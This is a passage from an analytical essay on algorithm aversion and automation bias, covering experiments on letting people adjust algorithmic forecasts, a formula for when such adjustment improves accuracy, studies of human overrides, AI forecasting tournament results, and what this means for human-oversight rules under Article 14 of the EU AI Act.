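Dietvorst and colleagues favour the explanation that people want some say over the result, and this fits the 2-percentile result best. It also fits Cheng and Chouldechova's finding that outcome and process control together achieve no more than either alone, which is expected if a little influence is enough. Their result for training methods is harder to explain this way, because people who choose a method have no say over any single forecast. The explanation could be broadened to cover influence at any stage, but then choosing the inputs should also work, and so far it hasn't clearly done so. The difference between investing and dating suggests that the wish for a say may also vary with what is at stake.

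The remaining possibility is that people dislike all-or-nothing commitment. Kotzian and colleagues argue that the usual experiments exaggerate algorithm aversion by making people abandon a forecast they have worked on and feel they own. When their participants could combine two forecasts as they liked, they found very little aversion. But ownership of a finished forecast can't fully explain the aversion, because participants making their first choice in the 2018 experiments, and those in both replications, had to decide before they had made any forecasts. They were reluctant to give up the chance to use their own judgment.

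The commitment account could mean that people want a way out of relying on the algorithm, or only that they don't want to hand over everything. The second version is hard to distinguish from wanting some say. Limiting changes to 2 percentiles commits people to the algorithm almost completely, which counts against the first version but not the second. Letting people choose a training method counts more clearly against the commitment account, because it raised uptake while leaving people fully committed to whatever the model produced.

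An experiment could separate the two by letting people abandon the algorithm partway through but not alter its forecasts. If this raised uptake as much as adjustable forecasts do, that would suggest people mainly want the option to stop using the algorithm. The 2018 group that could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts comes closest to this design, but overruling a forecast also gives people a say over the result.

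## When does the power to adjust lead to better decisions, and what follows for AI advice?

Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts gets more of them to use it but usually makes those forecasts a little worse. A short formula shows which effect wins. Call uptake p₀ when people can't change the forecasts and p₁ when they can. H is the average error of people's own forecasts, M is the error of the untouched algorithm, and A is the algorithm's error after people have adjusted it. Without adjustment, a share p₀ of people miss by M and the rest miss by H, so the average error across everyone is p₀M + (1 − p₀)H. With adjustment, it is p₁A + (1 − p₁)H. Adjustment therefore improves accuracy when

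p₁(H − A) > p₀(H − M)

In the share-price experiment by Gubaydullina and colleagues, uptake of the computer's forecasts rose from 44.2% to 69.2% when students could adjust them. The average error was €18.28 for students who relied on their own forecasts, €13.40 for the computer's unadjusted forecasts and €13.52 for the adjusted ones. By the formula, offering the computer's forecasts should reduce the average error by €3.29 with adjustment and €2.16 without it, so allowing adjustment should reduce the error by a little over €1.10. The actual reduction was €1.04, from €16.18 in the group that couldn't adjust the forecasts to €15.14 in the group that could.

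The students' changes added only 12 cents to the computer's average error. The gain would have disappeared only if the changes had added nearly €1.80, bringing A to about €15.2. A €1.75 limit on adjustments would have prevented this, because moving a forecast by €1.75 can't add more than €1.75 to its error. The students would then have gained overall however badly they adjusted, provided uptake had risen as much as it did with the €5 limit.

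Rearranging the formula gives the rule of thumb that adjustments can waste up to 1 − p₀/p₁ of the algorithm's advantage over people before they cancel the gain from higher uptake. That share is 36% in the share-price experiment and 58% in the 2018 laboratory study, where uptake rose from 32% to 76%. But if adjustability raises uptake only from 90% to 95%, the share is about 5%.

The formula assumes that H, M and A stay the same whoever chooses the algorithm, which is probably not quite true. The published averages imply that students who refused the algorithm missed by about €18.40 when they couldn't adjust it and €18.80 when they could, though the second figure comes from only 16 people. It would be a bigger problem if the people who refuse an algorithm forecast well without it, because persuading them to use it would then help less than the average suggests.

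Even where adjustment helps, it is a second-best policy. If every student had used the computer's forecasts unchanged, the average error would have been €13.40, about €1.70 lower than in the group that could adjust them.

### Can people tell which forecasts to change?

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested a case in which greater use of the model could not improve accuracy. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, did the maths-percentile task from the 2018 paper, but chose between a statistical model and another participant rather than between the model and their own judgment. The researchers selected other participants' forecasts that were within about 2 percentiles of the model's, and told everyone that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

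One group had to accept the forecasts of whichever source they chose, and they chose the model 66% of the time. The other group could change the forecasts without limit, and chose the model 7 percentage points more often. But their average error was 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 in the first group (p = 0.04). Because the two sources were equally good, choosing the model more often could not offset any harm from the changes. The people who could adjust also rated their confidence in their forecasts higher, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41.

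Participants changed 63% of the forecasts they could change, but they were slightly less likely to change the worst ones. They changed 60% of the forecasts that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the rest, and they made smaller changes to the bad forecasts. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail to act as an "emergency brake".

That conclusion goes further than the design allows. Participants saw the same nine facts that the model used and got no feedback. The model presumably makes large errors when a student does much better or worse than others with a similar profile, and nothing in the profile would reveal which students those are. Participants could have found these errors only by noticing a pattern in the nine facts that the model did not capture. The task used only 20 students, so the large errors came from about five of them, and peculiarities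 in those five profiles could explain a gap of four percentage points. Sele and Chugunova note that the quality of adjustments may depend on what the monitors know.

The study contains some evidence of automation bias, which is accepting an automated recommendation that one should have questioned. Participants were as likely to change the model's forecasts as another person's, but when they did, they moved the model's by almost a percentile less, even though the two sets of forecasts were nearly identical.

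### When people know more than the algorithm

Company forecasters often have information that their software lacks, such as news of a promotion or a lost customer. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies whose staff routinely adjusted the output of a statistical system. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that staff were too optimistic.

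The staff chose which forecasts to change, so these results don't mean that larger changes are better in themselves. More likely, people make large changes when they know something specific and small ones when they are only tinkering. A tight limit would then block the useful changes and allow the tinkering. Suppose a planner knows that a promotion will add 300 units to expected sales of 1,000. If the software limits changes to 5%, the planner can raise the forecast only to 1,050, which is still 250 units too low.

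Where staff learn things the algorithm can't, it might therefore be better to let them make small changes freely and ask for a written reason for large ones. Being able to make small changes may be enough to get staff to accept the algorithm, and mistakes in those changes would do little harm.

However, extra information doesn't guarantee good overrides. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) cites research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang on judges who could overrule an algorithm in bail decisions. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, although they presumably knew things about each case that it did not. The other 10% did better, so an employer with enough data could check each person's record before deciding how much freedom to allow.

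People may make some harmful overrides for reasons other than improving accuracy. Weitzner's paper presents a theoretical model of a worker who wants to look skilled. The worker sees an algorithm's prediction and some private evidence, then predicts which of two outcomes will happen. The private evidence is more reliable than the algorithm if the worker is high-skill and less reliable if the worker is low-skill. The manager sees both predictions and the outcome, but doesn't know how skilled the worker is.

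Weitzner shows that low-skill workers must override the algorithm at least some of the time, even when they know it is more likely to be right. The firm would do best if they always followed it. But then only high-skill workers would ever disagree with the algorithm, so disagreeing would prove that a worker was skilled, and low-skill workers would have a reason to disagree too.

Suppose that high-skill workers are right 80% of the time on their own, low-skill workers 60% and the algorithm 70%, with equal numbers of high-skill and low-skill workers. If only the low-skill workers follow the algorithm, the workforce is right 75% of the time. If the low-skill workers always trust their own evidence too, accuracy falls to 70%, the same as using the algorithm alone.

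Weitzner's model also predicts more overriding when the algorithm is less accurate, partly because the worker then loses less by overriding. Some related evidence comes from medicine, where Shaffer and colleagues found in 2013 that patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. Reputation is unlikely to explain the 2018 results, since an anonymous online participant has no manager to impress. In a workplace, concern for reputation could add to the reluctance those experiments measured, and letting staff adjust forecasts would give them an easy way to show that they contribute.

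### Do people rely on current AI too little or too much?

Algorithm aversion leads people to rely on algorithms too little, but people can also rely on them too much. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses two terms from 1997, "disuse" for too little reliance on automation and "misuse" for too much, and treats both as ways for people and machines to work badly together. Recent studies have found both. The literature review in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, cites work where people put too much weight on algorithms that seemed accurate, and other work where staff overrode AI because they preferred their own expertise.

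Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tried to measure both failures in one task. Participants decided from a few visible features whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then saw a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared 236 cadets surveyed in 2025 at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries surveyed in 2022.

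In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time and rejected right advice 45.1% of the time. For the cadets, the figures were 3.9% and 44.4%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias.

Their totals cast doubt on this. Each person had five easier rounds and got AI advice in about 45% of them, which makes roughly 1,580 rounds with advice for the public and 520 for the cadets. The percentages come from 1,592 and 516 rounds, so they seem to include every round with AI advice. But advice that is right or wrong at random will contradict a person's first answer only about half the time. When the advice agrees with a correct first answer, a person who keeps that answer would apparently count as rejecting the advice. The 45% figure for aversion is therefore probably much too high.

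Kahn and colleagues estimated that, in rounds with wrong advice, 18.2% of the public and 8.3% of the cadets switched to the wrong answer. These figures may be too low, because people whose first answer already matched the wrong advice could not switch to it. The cadets also paid more attention to how reliable the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. The cadets' training might explain the difference, but they were also much better at the task from the start.

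The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when corrections took extra work, or when they already viewed AI favourably. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, some experiments have found that time pressure makes people rely more on automation, and others have found the reverse.

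Language models differ from the algorithms in the 2018 experiments in that users can nearly always edit the output. Someone who asks a chatbot for a forecast or a draft is already in something like the use-freely condition. They already have the power to adjust, so offering it can't raise uptake, and the important question is whether their edits improve the output. The finding is more useful where people must accept or reject a system's output unchanged, as with an automated score or an AI agent that acts without asking.

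### What changes when AI forecasts as well as experts?

Unlike the simple models in most of these studies, current AI systems can forecast a wide range of real events, and they have improved quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero means equal performance:

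| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The choice of bots matters, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reached a similar conclusion on different questions. Superforecasters have exceptional forecasting records, which most AI users do not. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that language models had already overtaken the median member of the public by October 2025.

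For an ordinary user, then, H is well above M on questions like these. Refusing the AI loses more accuracy than it used to, so there is more benefit in persuading people to use it, and also in limiting how much they change its forecasts. For a top forecaster, H and M are about equal, so using the AI hardly improves accuracy unless the forecaster and the AI together do better than either alone.

Combining the professionals' and bots' forecasts could work well, because the two groups were strong on different questions. In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The tournaments scored people and bots separately, though, so the results don't show whether professionals would improve an AI's forecasts by editing them, or would know which ones to edit.

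As AI improves, its remaining mistakes may also become harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who rarely see a system fail have little reason to keep checking it.

### What does this mean for human oversight rules?

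A tiny amount of control can persuade people to accept a system. In the 2018 study, letting them adjust forecasts by up to 2 percentiles was enough. Catching the system's errors takes much more, because the person must be able to reverse a wrong output and have some way of knowing that it is wrong.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is about catching errors. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and stop the system safely. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

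These duties do not yet apply to most high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into regulated products such as machinery and lifts. The Commission's updated text marks no change to the wording of Article 14.

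A tight limit on adjustments fits poorly with this article. If staff could move an applicant's risk score by at most two points, they might accept the system more readily, but they couldn't correct a score that was badly wrong. To comply, the employer would presumably also have to let them set the score aside. That would bring back the unlimited overrides that cancelled the accuracy gain in the online airline experiment.

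The right to override an algorithm is also weak evidence that oversight works. Sele and Chugunova's participants could change any forecast as much as they liked, and they ended up more confident and less accurate. Most of them believed that a person should nearly always monitor algorithms that make important decisions. An organisation could therefore satisfy its staff and the public with an override that catches very few errors.

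To find out whether its overseers catch errors, an organisation would have to check how many wrong outputs they reverse and how many right ones they wrongly change. Counting overrides would be a poor substitute, because in Weitzner's model workers already have a reason to override too often, and a target for overrides would give them another. Overseers are more likely to catch errors if corrections take little effort and they have information that the AI lacks. Recording their own judgment before they see the AI's may also help, so that its answer doesn't become their starting point. The two-person rule for biometric matches comes closest to requiring an independent check, but if both people see the system's match first, they may make the same mistake.
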